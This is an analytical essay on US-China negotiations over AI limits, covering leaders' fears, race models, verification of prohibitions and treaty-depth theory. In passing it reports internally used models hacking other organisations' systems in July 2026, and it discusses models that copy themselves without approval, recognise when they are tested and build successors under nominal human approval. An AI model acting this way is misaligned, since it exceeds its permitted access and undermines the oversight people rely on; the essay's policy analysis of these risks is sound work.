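Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war over AI, partly because both have nuclear weapons. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such dismissal would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also remove the fear that is supposed to restrain the race.

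### What Chinese leaders and experts fear

Xi has publicly endorsed human control of AI more than once. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety and urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). He made the same point to Trump in Shenzhen four months later.

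China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, describes a possible future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. The 2025 edition added preventing loss of control to its principles. The framework is guidance, not law, but it describes the danger in much the same terms as Western researchers do.

Chinese officials may not usually have this danger in mind when they talk about loss of control. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that the phrase has many definitions in China, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The usual Chinese term, *shikong*, just means "out of control", and people also use it for a skidding car or a riot.

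The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported several ways Chinese experts discussed the risk around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading think tank, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed loss of control over AI agents alongside terrorist misuse and deepfakes. If Beijing mostly fears disorder, it can respond by policing how people use AI while its companies keep building more powerful systems.

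China's behaviour is also ambiguous. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that talk of such a race comes mostly from Americans. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. But Roussel and colleagues point out that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. If Rendall and colleagues are right, Beijing is holding back while it hears Washington promise to win. That is the worst position in the game, and a government in that position does better if it starts to race.

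### What American leaders fear

Trump has shown some awareness of the danger. In January 2025 he spoke of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away". In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) took this as a sign that he understood the risk of losing control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, May 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Bessent that described a standing administration effort to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems.

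But most official American statements are about misuse. Bessent said after the May summit that talks with China would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. According to Xiao, the executive order and memorandum on AI security that the administration issued in June emphasised cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. The administration has acted on such concerns at some cost to American companies. The Center for American Progress reported that the administration's export controls took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks.

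Fear of misuse affects the incentive to race less than fear of losing control does. Only fear of losing control gives a government a reason not to build a system, since it can deal with terrorists by restricting who gets a model and still build the next one as fast as it can.

On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A player in either game could say this, since racing is the best response to a racing rival in both. Taken literally, it leaves open what Washington would do if China agreed to stop. Later that month, Trump said he wouldn't brake because America was "leading by a lot". That is harder to reconcile with an assurance game, because a lead is a reason to keep racing even if China stops.

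### The July 2026 incidents

In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training of new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The incidents gave both governments a concrete example of what a lasting loss of control might look like, though neither incident was one.

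In the United States, the incidents strengthened calls to slow frontier development, and state prosecutors opened investigations into OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a Georgetown University research centre, said that honestly showing China what had happened would be a powerful way to influence it.

Chinese commentators saw reasons both to cooperate and to blame American companies. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, noted that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped to contain the OpenAI incident. She took this as evidence that countries need each other's help when AI fails unexpectedly. A more combative post from the state broadcaster CCTV in early September said that Washington should investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict anything, and that talks must separate genuine security threats from technological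 competition.

Trump and Xi had already agreed to the official dialogue in Beijing in May, before the incidents. The Center for American Progress thought the shock had made leaders on both sides more willing to engage, which seems likely, though the evidence is mostly timing. The two governments then set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the Trump administration still refused to slow down. Tan's model predicts this after a warning shot, but one would also expect it if Washington thought a much worse accident was unlikely.

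### Fear of falling behind

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, doubts that safety drives Beijing. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he argues that the Chinese government mainly fears falling further behind the United States. At the only official AI dialogue of the Biden years, in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, but he writes that Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American limits on chip sales. He estimated that China was only eight months behind, close enough to believe it could catch up. He also thinks Chinese leaders lack the sense of danger that the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Washington and Moscow.

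McGuire's account of the 2024 meeting is good evidence of China's priorities at the time, but weaker evidence of its priorities in late 2026, after Mythos, the July incidents and Xi's speeches. He also compares the fear of falling behind with the fear of terrorists using AI, not with the fear of AI escaping control. A government can fear both falling behind and losing control. The game includes both fears, and the incentive to race depends on how large each one is.

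The Center for American Progress argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to worry about rogue AI. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders trust themselves to manage their own companies and are more afraid that an American company will release an uncontrollable system.

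If so, the Party has a strong motive to talk but a weaker one to hold back. Suppose Beijing puts the risk from an American race at 10% but the risk from a Chinese one at 2%. It would badly want the United States to stop, but if that happened, Beijing could expect 3.6 points from racing alone and only 3 from restraint, so it would race.

Concern for the regime could also make Beijing more reckless. Brundage and Werner warn that if the Party came to see American AI as a threat to its rule, it might cut corners on safety or even go to war. In the game, this fear lowers Beijing's payoff for being left behind. If that payoff falls from 0 to −5 and both governments put the risk of losing control at 10%, Beijing would still prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. But to hold back, it would have to be at least 86% sure that Washington was doing the same, up from 50%. Brundage and Werner therefore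 want the United States to reassure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the Party's authority.

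## How much inspection different AI prohibitions need

A government that prefers mutual restraint still needs to know whether its rival is complying. Compliance with even a bright line can be almost impossible to check, and how much that matters depends on what a state could gain by crossing the line.

### The risk of letting inspectors in

A state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time to prove that it was keeping an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom do. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. They must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what they learn than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming, even though both would be better off with a deal.

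In the 1990s, for example, the United States could not be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction unless inspectors searched his palaces and questioned the security office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Washington was also trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

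Inspectors are unnecessary if a rival can see enough from outside, and Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much is enough. Suppose a state that starts a secret weapons programme has a chance *s* of success in each period. If the programme hasn't succeeded yet, the rival has a chance *d* of detecting it, while success always comes to light. The agreement is worth up to *V* to the state, and a successful programme would leave it better off by *G* than getting caught. Ignoring the cost of the programme and the delay before it pays off, the state will keep the agreement if:

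[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] × *V* ≥ *s* × *G*

If the agreement is worth 10 and the programme has a 10% chance of success, a state that would gain 10 or less from success needs no watching. If it would gain 20, the rival needs at least an 11% chance of detecting the programme, and if it would gain 50, at least 44%. Faster programmes need closer watching. If the chance of success is 30%, a state that would gain 20 keeps the agreement only if the chance of detection is at least 43%.

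This helps to explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. They capped battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because states could quickly turn airliners into bombers and call up civilians. Inspectors could have checked such limits, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how short of war supplies it was.

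Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anytime and anywhere, then decided it couldn't accept such inspections of its own facilities. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles became possible after American officials proposed intrusive inspections at a single factory. They also devised a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

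Coe and Vaynman conclude that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none. This complicates the case for bright lines. A total ban is simpler to inspect in one way, since a single banned weapon proves a violation and nobody has to count the rest. But a ban can also make cheating more rewarding, in which case inspectors need a better chance of catching it.

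### Why AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 technologies on two features: how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

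A civilian nuclear programme can conceal a military one, but inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, so states have accepted intensive inspections. Inspecting a shipyard would expose other military secrets, but a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so spies can do most of the checking. With drones, cyber weapons and space weapons, military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones and inspections would expose other secrets. States have reached almost no agreements to limit them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems the "dead zone".

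Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies whose military uses are hard to verify without revealing other secrets. The same model might plan deliveries or air strikes, and an inspector might have to examine its inner workings to tell which. That access could expose everything else a government or company does with the model. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how they use such technologies instead of what they possess, but a rival can then respond only after the harm is done.

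Their verdict fits AI software better than the machines it runs on. Outsiders can find a large data centre because of its size, its heat and its many chips, which come from a few suppliers. A ban on a particular use follows their advice, but waiting to observe the banned behaviour does not help if that behaviour is a nuclear launch.

### What a violation would look like

The table compares the main proposals, with separate rows for self-replication and self-improvement because inspectors would face different problems with each.

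| Prohibition | A violation | Who might see it | Access needed | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on nuclear use | Launch system can act without a person's order | Insiders, perhaps spies | Nuclear command software and procedures | Little: some speed, at the risk of accidental war |
| Humans take part in major military actions | Machines start a large attack with nobody's approval | Commanders; the enemy sees only the attack | Weapon software and command records | Little if pressing a button counts, much if a person must judge each attack |
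| No unapproved self-replication | A system copies itself to other machines | Its developer or the machines' owners | Company and network records | Almost nothing if the copying is an accident |
| No unapproved self-improvement | AI agents build a better successor without staff approval | Staff at the laboratory | Code, research records and even small groups of chips | Possibly a decisive lead |
| A cap on training compute | A training run above the limit | Satellites, chip suppliers, staff | Data centres, chip counts and records of use | A more capable model than the rival may build |

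The nuclear line is simple to state but very hard to check. Inspectors would need to examine the software and procedures that control a country's nuclear weapons, and that knowledge could help an enemy disable the weapons. They would also have to keep coming back, because the host could reinstall the forbidden software after they left.

A state has little to gain by secretly breaking a ban on automatic nuclear launch. Automatic launch might save a few minutes, or ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. But a secret system can't deter an attack, because the enemy doesn't know it exists. The state would also risk a faulty sensor or program starting a nuclear war.

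The history of the Lima statement supports this reasoning. Biden and Xi failed to reach a similar agreement in November 2023. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written soon afterwards, warned that low trust and hard verification problems might delay a shared view. It also noted that Washington had nothing to give up, since its 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed it to human control. The two presidents made the Lima statement a year later without any means of verification. Checking compliance had not become noticeably easier by then, so verification probably wasn't the main obstacle.

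Domestic politics may also have mattered. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty about a country's politics, such as that caused by a change of leader, can help rivals reach agreements. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception choose intensive verification. The Lima statement had no monitoring, which is roughly what she would predict for the first group. It came eleven days after Trump won the American election, though officials had already been negotiating it for months.

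#### Military action in general

The Shenzhen understanding about major military actions is harder to judge. Reuters reported that Bessent expected it to survive the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. He may be right, but perhaps only because the understanding requires so little. If an officer can satisfy the rule by pressing one button for a thousand drones, breaking it would save only a few seconds, and there would be little to inspect.

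A stricter rule requiring a person to assess each target would be much more useful but much harder to enforce. A force that secretly let machines choose targets could react faster and keep fighting when the enemy jammed its communications. The enemy would see the attack but not whether a person had approved it. To check, inspectors would need weapon software and command records from across the armed forces, the kind of access Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse.

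#### Copying and self-improvement

If an AI system copies itself against its developer's wishes, both governments have reason to want to know. Hiding the escape would only spare the government where it happens embarrassment, and that government may need help finding the copies. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September may therefore be more useful than inspectors for this prohibition. The Beijing scientists' wording also allows a government that wants many copies to approve them.

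Those scientists also wanted to forbid AI models from having the ability to copy themselves without approval. An inspector would then have to test the models, which AI companies guard closely. Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that developers cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. So even an inspector with full access might not be able to tell whether a model has the forbidden ability.

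Self-improvement is different because a state could gain enormously by cheating. Scher considers how governments could check a ban on AI research, which is broader than a ban on unapproved self-improvement but raises many of the same problems. He cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used for AI. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

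A secret laboratory would still need more chips eventually, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. Inspectors could also review the code for every training run at the large data centres they monitor and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. A cheat that discovered better methods in secret might then be unable to use them on the largest machines.

A secret project that breaks a prohibition could also be exposed through its researchers, some of whom might talk. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, so intelligence agencies could watch many of them. These checks would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, and far fewer people could reveal it.

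The line also depends on the word "unapproved". A laboratory could let AI agents do nearly all the work while an employee approved each week's results without understanding them. The records would be perfect, so an inspector could show a violation only by proving that the approval was meaningless. Enforcing this apparent bright line would therefore require a judgment about how carefully people supervise the agents.

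#### Computing power

A cap on computing power is the easiest of these limits to check from outside, if the cap is high. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Such a site needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In the test behind the 10-megawatt figure, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

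What this means for a cap depends on where governments set it. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, four of which specify a cap on training. Two choose 10^27 operations, one 10^25 and one 10^24. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a hidden site would take this long to exceed each cap:

| Chips at the hidden site | Cap of 10^27 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^24 |
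|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 290 days | 3 days | 7 hours |

A lower cap on training compute needs more intrusive inspection, even though it is just as simple to state. A single site small enough to escape satellite detection would need about eight years to exceed a cap of 10^27 operations, but a site with cooling equipment the size of a hospital's could exceed a cap of 10^24 in a month. The problem would grow as governments lowered the cap to keep up with better training methods.

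These figures assume that nobody tries to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal. A state could also train one model across several small linked sites.

The other way to find hidden computing power is to track the chips. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, far more than a secret project would need to break any of these caps. Tracking new chips is more promising, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory they need. But China is building its own chip industry, and as its chips improve,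 foreign suppliers will know less about how many it has. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips that Washington would let them buy, though he thought their domestic alternatives were many years behind.

### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on people: governments can reward whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies. Governments could start all three with little preparation, since the methods have long histories elsewhere. The main weakness is that a loyal team, especially a small one, may keep its secret. Scher suggests asylum for a whistleblower's family and large rewards, like those the American financial regulator pays people who report fraud.

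The other three methods rely on equipment. Security features inside the chips could record what runs on them. Devices between the chips could intercept the data they exchange and compare it with what the owner has declared. Or sensors could measure electricity use while a trusted computer repeated part of the declared work to check the declaration. These methods could give much stronger evidence without exposing the owner's models and data to inspectors. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until engineers make substantial progress.

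Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras right away. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make this easier by having states gather their AI chips in declared facilities. Scher and Thiergart think more access can often make up for missing technology, but by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, rivals are reluctant to give that access. Most of the methods that would best protect secrets still need years of work.

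One possible exception resembles the missile factory's sensor. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and watch the building but wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart believe engineers could divide a data centre this way with minor changes to existing equipment.

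Research since then has made some progress on declared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, without a processor that both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips had done, but it wouldn't help them find undeclared chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a ban on research, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

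### Does a limit bind only the honest side?

A week before the May 2026 summit, the American think tank R Street argued that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* warns that when violations are hard to detect, an agreement holds back the side that keeps it, to the other side's advantage. The other side can withdraw openly, as Japan did from the naval treaties in the 1930s after its rivals had planned their fleets around them, or stay and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be easy to cheat on because permitted research looks the same as forbidden research and nothing in AI can be counted the way warship tonnage can.

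The naval treaties are a poor example of this danger. According to Coe and Vaynman, the great powers could use espionage to check compliance with the limits on large warships, and they spent less on those ships for over a decade. Japan's departure hurt its rivals, but inspectors cannot keep a state from leaving an agreement. Governments can count chips and estimate how much training they could do, so R Street also goes too far in claiming that AI has no equivalent of tonnage. The better objection is that these numbers will become a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

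R Street's argument is strongest for self-improvement, where a country that cheated could gain a lead and might not be caught. It is weakest for nuclear launch decisions, because if China secretly let a machine decide to launch its missiles, the United States would be in more danger but would not have lost an advantage by keeping humans in charge of its own. R Street supports voluntary norms and wants the two countries to work towards a consensus on military AI, so it might have few objections to a statement like Lima's.

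For limits between these extremes, inspectors need to catch violations only often enough to deter cheating. In the earlier example, a state that would gain 50 from a secret programme kept the agreement if it faced a 44% chance of detection. Suppose whistleblowers, spies and satellites each have an independent 20% chance of spotting the programme. It would escape all three 51% of the time, so together they have a 49% chance of detecting it, which is enough to deter the state.

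But detection deters cheating only if somebody acts on it. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says that the United States often avoids confronting violators to protect negotiations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a government expected the United States to act on only half the violations it found, a 49% chance of detection would deter cheating no better than a chance of about 25% with a certain response, and adding inspectors would not make the United States more likely to respond.

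The reward for cheating can also grow after an agreement takes effect. If AI made attacks so fast that waiting for a human meant losing a battle, a secretly automated army would have a great advantage, and a promise that needed no inspection in 2026 might later need a lot of it. The two governments would then have to negotiate inspections when each had more to hide.

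## Why agreements between unwilling parties end up shallow

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a government can refuse inspections or any other term it dislikes. In a 1980 book about fisheries, the political scientist Arild Underdal drew a general conclusion from this, which he called the law of the least ambitious program. If an agreement needs the consent of every important party, and each judges it purely on its merits, joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, 2006). Critics make the same point when they complain that such an agreement is a lowest common denominator.

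The law gives only the highest level an agreement can reach, and the actual level may be lower. Suppose two governments rank limits on AI from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete ban). The less willing one likes 3 best and judges every other level by how far it is from 3, whether stricter or laxer. It finds 6 as bad as no limit at all, so it would accept anything below 6. If the other government likes 7 best, the two can agree on any level from 3 to almost 6.

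The stricter options in that range can win even when everyone has a veto. Hovi and Sprinz describe a vote on two proposals that everyone prefers to no change. If the milder one comes up first, the party that wants more can veto it, knowing that the other side will then accept the stricter one over no change.

An agreement with several parts can be even shallower, because the least willing party may differ from one part to the next. Suppose Washington would accept inspections but no cap on training, while Beijing would accept a cap but no inspections. Both terms would fail if negotiated separately, but they might pass as a package if each government values what it gains more than what it concedes. Diplomats call this issue linkage. It avoids the limit set by the least willing party on each measure because the parties judge the package as a whole.

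### How reluctant parties move

Underdal recognised that arguments, side payments and political pressure can also move a reluctant party. In the 1980s the members of the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants, and every government had a veto. Britain wanted the weakest limits. The others compensated the governments that had sided with Britain until it stood alone, and it gave in. Underdal later narrowed his law to parties that an agreement cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for instance, could take effect without the United States, and did so after the United States had rejected it.

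Most of these escapes require more than two parties. In a two-party agreement, Washington and Beijing cannot outvote or isolate each other, and neither can be left out. They can still compensate each other or link AI to other issues, and their negotiators already discuss it alongside trade. But Underdal assumed that each state cares only about its own gains. A rival also cares how strong the other becomes, so if Beijing demanded advanced chips in exchange for accepting a limit on AI, Washington might decide that supplying them defeated the purpose.

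A veto can also protect a strict rule once it exists. After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any permanent member could block their removal, so control over the sanctions passed from the members most sceptical of them to those most in favour. A two-power agreement lacks this protection if either side can leave.

### Why states keep most of their treaties

States keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and by the early 1990s some scholars had concluded that enforcement matters little. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that states mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She goes to concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, and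 hears few mistakes in either. She decides that rehearsals are useless because she hasn't noticed that her own orchestras now play easier pieces.

A treaty's depth is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway, and it is the equivalent of a piece's difficulty. The Lima statement had almost no depth for the United States, which already had the same policy. Even if Washington keeps that promise, its record will be weak evidence that it would keep one that required it to change its policy.

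Downs and colleagues illustrated the problem with two countries that each tax the other's goods at 100% if they have no treaty. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gain as the cuts get deeper. To deter cheating on a 5% cut, a country only needs to threaten to restore its tariffs for two periods. Under their assumptions, even a threat to restore them forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

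American and Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s fit this account. The 1972 interim agreement froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, which followed, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50–70%. Later treaties made much deeper cuts, but Downs and colleagues hesitated to count them as exceptions because the Soviet political system was changing so much that nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have built without them.

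In trade, stronger enforcement came with deeper commitments. Under the earlier world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed to much lower trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

Their oil tanker case is more relevant to bright lines. For more than two decades, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. From 1978, governments instead required separate tanks for ballast water. Owners had strong reasons not to install them, yet nearly all did, because a port could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost about $20,000.

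A ship either has the required tanks or it doesn't, so inspectors could spot a violation before any oil reached the sea. The simple rule worked better than the graded one, and it wasn't shallow, since owners had to pay for equipment they did not want. The proposal to divide data centres into small groups of chips is the same kind of rule, but no foreign authority can detain an American or Chinese data centre the way a port can detain a ship. Downs and colleagues picked their cases as counterexamples, so the cases cannot show how often deep agreements need enforcement.

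### How slow detection limits depth

A simple model shows how much detection matters. Suppose two states sign an agreement of depth *d*, worth *d* a year to each. A state that secretly cheats gains a further *d*² a year, so cheating is much more tempting under a deep agreement than a shallow one. After *k* years the other state discovers the cheating and ends the agreement for good. Each state values a gain next year at a fraction δ of the same gain this year.

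A cheat gains *d*² in each of the first *k* years, then loses *d* in every later year. Counting later years for less, the state will keep the agreement if *d*² × (1 − δ^*k*) is no more than *d* × δ^*k*, which means:

*d* ≤ δ^*k* / (1 − δ^*k*)

If δ is 0.8, the two states can sustain a depth of 4 when detection takes one year but only about 1 when it takes three, even though neither has become greedier or less patient.

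| Value of next year's gain (δ) | Detected after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The bottom row may apply to governments that expect AI to transform the balance of power within a few years, because they have little reason to protect an agreement they think will soon stop mattering.

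The victim's response matters as much as how quickly it detects a violation. With δ at 0.8 and detection after one year, the depth that two states can sustain falls from 4 to 0.8 if the victim suspends the agreement for only one year before resuming cooperation. A bright line can shorten the detection delay, *k*, because *k* also includes the time that governments spend arguing about whether something was a violation, but it doesn't help them find a secret laboratory.

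Cheating may also be less tempting than the model assumes. If fear of losing control halved what a state expected to gain by cheating, every figure in the table would double. If a state would gain nothing by cheating, as may be true of secretly automating nuclear launch, detection would not limit the depth of an agreement.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that the victim of cheating can still retaliate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes that this assumption fails in some civil wars, where a faction that seizes power can cripple its opponents before they respond. An AI system that gave its owner a decisive lead would likewise prevent retaliation. A ban on building it would then fail, however patient the parties were, unless the other side could detect cheating before it succeeded.

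### Why a lasting deal is harder to bargain

Fearon's main argument is that states have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and if they expect it to last, each has more reason to hold out for better terms.

In his model, two states can enforce either of two deals, but each state prefers a different one. Both refuse to budge until one gives in, and meanwhile both bear the cost of having no agreement. Let *s* be the yearly difference in value between a state's better and worse deal, *c*₁ and *c*₂ the yearly costs of having no agreement, and *r* the rate at which the states discount the future. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is:

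*s* / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *s*])

Suppose *s*, the difference between the deals, is 1 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. If both discount the future at 10% a year, they take a year on average to agree, but at 2% they take five years. So the patience that makes a deal enforceable also delays it. If *s* is only 0.1, the average wait at a 10% discount rate falls to about a month. Another advantage of a bright line is therefore that a prohibition with only one natural version leaves the parties less to fight over.

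These figures are for the worst case, and states in the same position may settle sooner. Fearon also concedes that if states can propose compromises, theory does not clearly predict whether patience causes delay.

He uses the early Cold War to question how much of the shallowness comes from fear of cheating. If that fear were the main obstacle, leaders would have regretted missing deeper agreements and looked for better ways to monitor them. But in June 1955 Secretary of State Dulles was waiting for better terms. He wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Trump's remark that America was "leading by a lot" suggests similar reasoning, though he may not want a deal at all.

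If Washington is holding out, better verification would not by itself produce a deeper agreement, because making more deals enforceable would also give the two governments more to bargain over. Fearon also predicts that when governments think nobody could monitor a deal, they may discuss how to make monitoring possible, commit to something vague for political reasons, or not bargain at all. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi endorsed in November without defining them look like a vague commitment of this kind.

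### What a shallow agreement can still do

Chayes and Chayes, two American lawyers, had already defended modest treaties against the charge that they settle for the lowest common denominator. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Violations more often happen because the wording is unclear, the government lacks the means to comply, or the required changes take time. On this view, which scholars call the managerial school, governments should clarify rules, share information and help each other comply instead of threatening punishment.

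AI prohibitions differ in how easily a government could break them by accident. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states test them, whereas a state that promises to cut air pollution has to control power companies and drivers. Similarly, a government that promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons has to control only its own forces. To ban AI systems from self-replicating, it would have to control private laboratories, and it could fail even if it intended to comply. Clear definitions and technical help would then do more good than sanctions.

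Chayes and Chayes also think that a treaty changes how officials behave. Once a rule exists, following it becomes routine, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues. This matters for an agreement that requires no change in behavior when states sign it. If faster missiles later made automatic launch attractive to American generals, the Lima statement would become deeper with no change to its text, and anyone who wanted to abandon it would have to argue against an existing rule.

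A treaty can also increase what a violator loses. Chayes and Chayes argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have made a limited military or political response. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, they argue, would have damaged relations in every area. In the model above, suppose a party that cheated also lost other benefits worth 2 a year. With δ at 0.8 and detection after three years, the sustainable depth would double from about 1 to about 2.

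Moscow's actual breach of that treaty only partly supports them. The Soviet government built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States complained for years and made progress on other arms agreements depend on the issue, but never seriously considered withdrawing. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Patience worked because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain, under which neither side built a nationwide defence. A secret AI project might threaten a bargain long before diplomats could resolve the dispute.

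The two schools disagree mainly about what comes after shallow agreements. Chayes and Chayes hope that modest commitments will grow as governments gain experience, and Bodansky (2016), in *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*, thought that the Paris deal's modesty made it a firmer foundation than the more ambitious Kyoto Protocol. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation often begins with agreements that need little enforcement, but doubt that it can go much deeper without more enforcement. Information could help on either view. If regular talks let each government notice cheating after two years instead of three, the sustainable depth in the model would rise from about 1 to 1.8. The incident channel agreed in September will help governments notice cheating sooner only if they use it to share information about more than accidents.

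### Two powers or all states

Each additional party whose consent is required can lower the strictest limit that all of them will accept. Suppose the strictest limit each government would accept were a random number between 0 and 10. The lower of two such numbers averages 3.3, while the lowest of 195 averages about 0.05. The economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow, where "narrow" means having few members, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. Barrett (2015) asked in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* whether 195 states had reached consensus on climate change in Paris because the agreement required so little.

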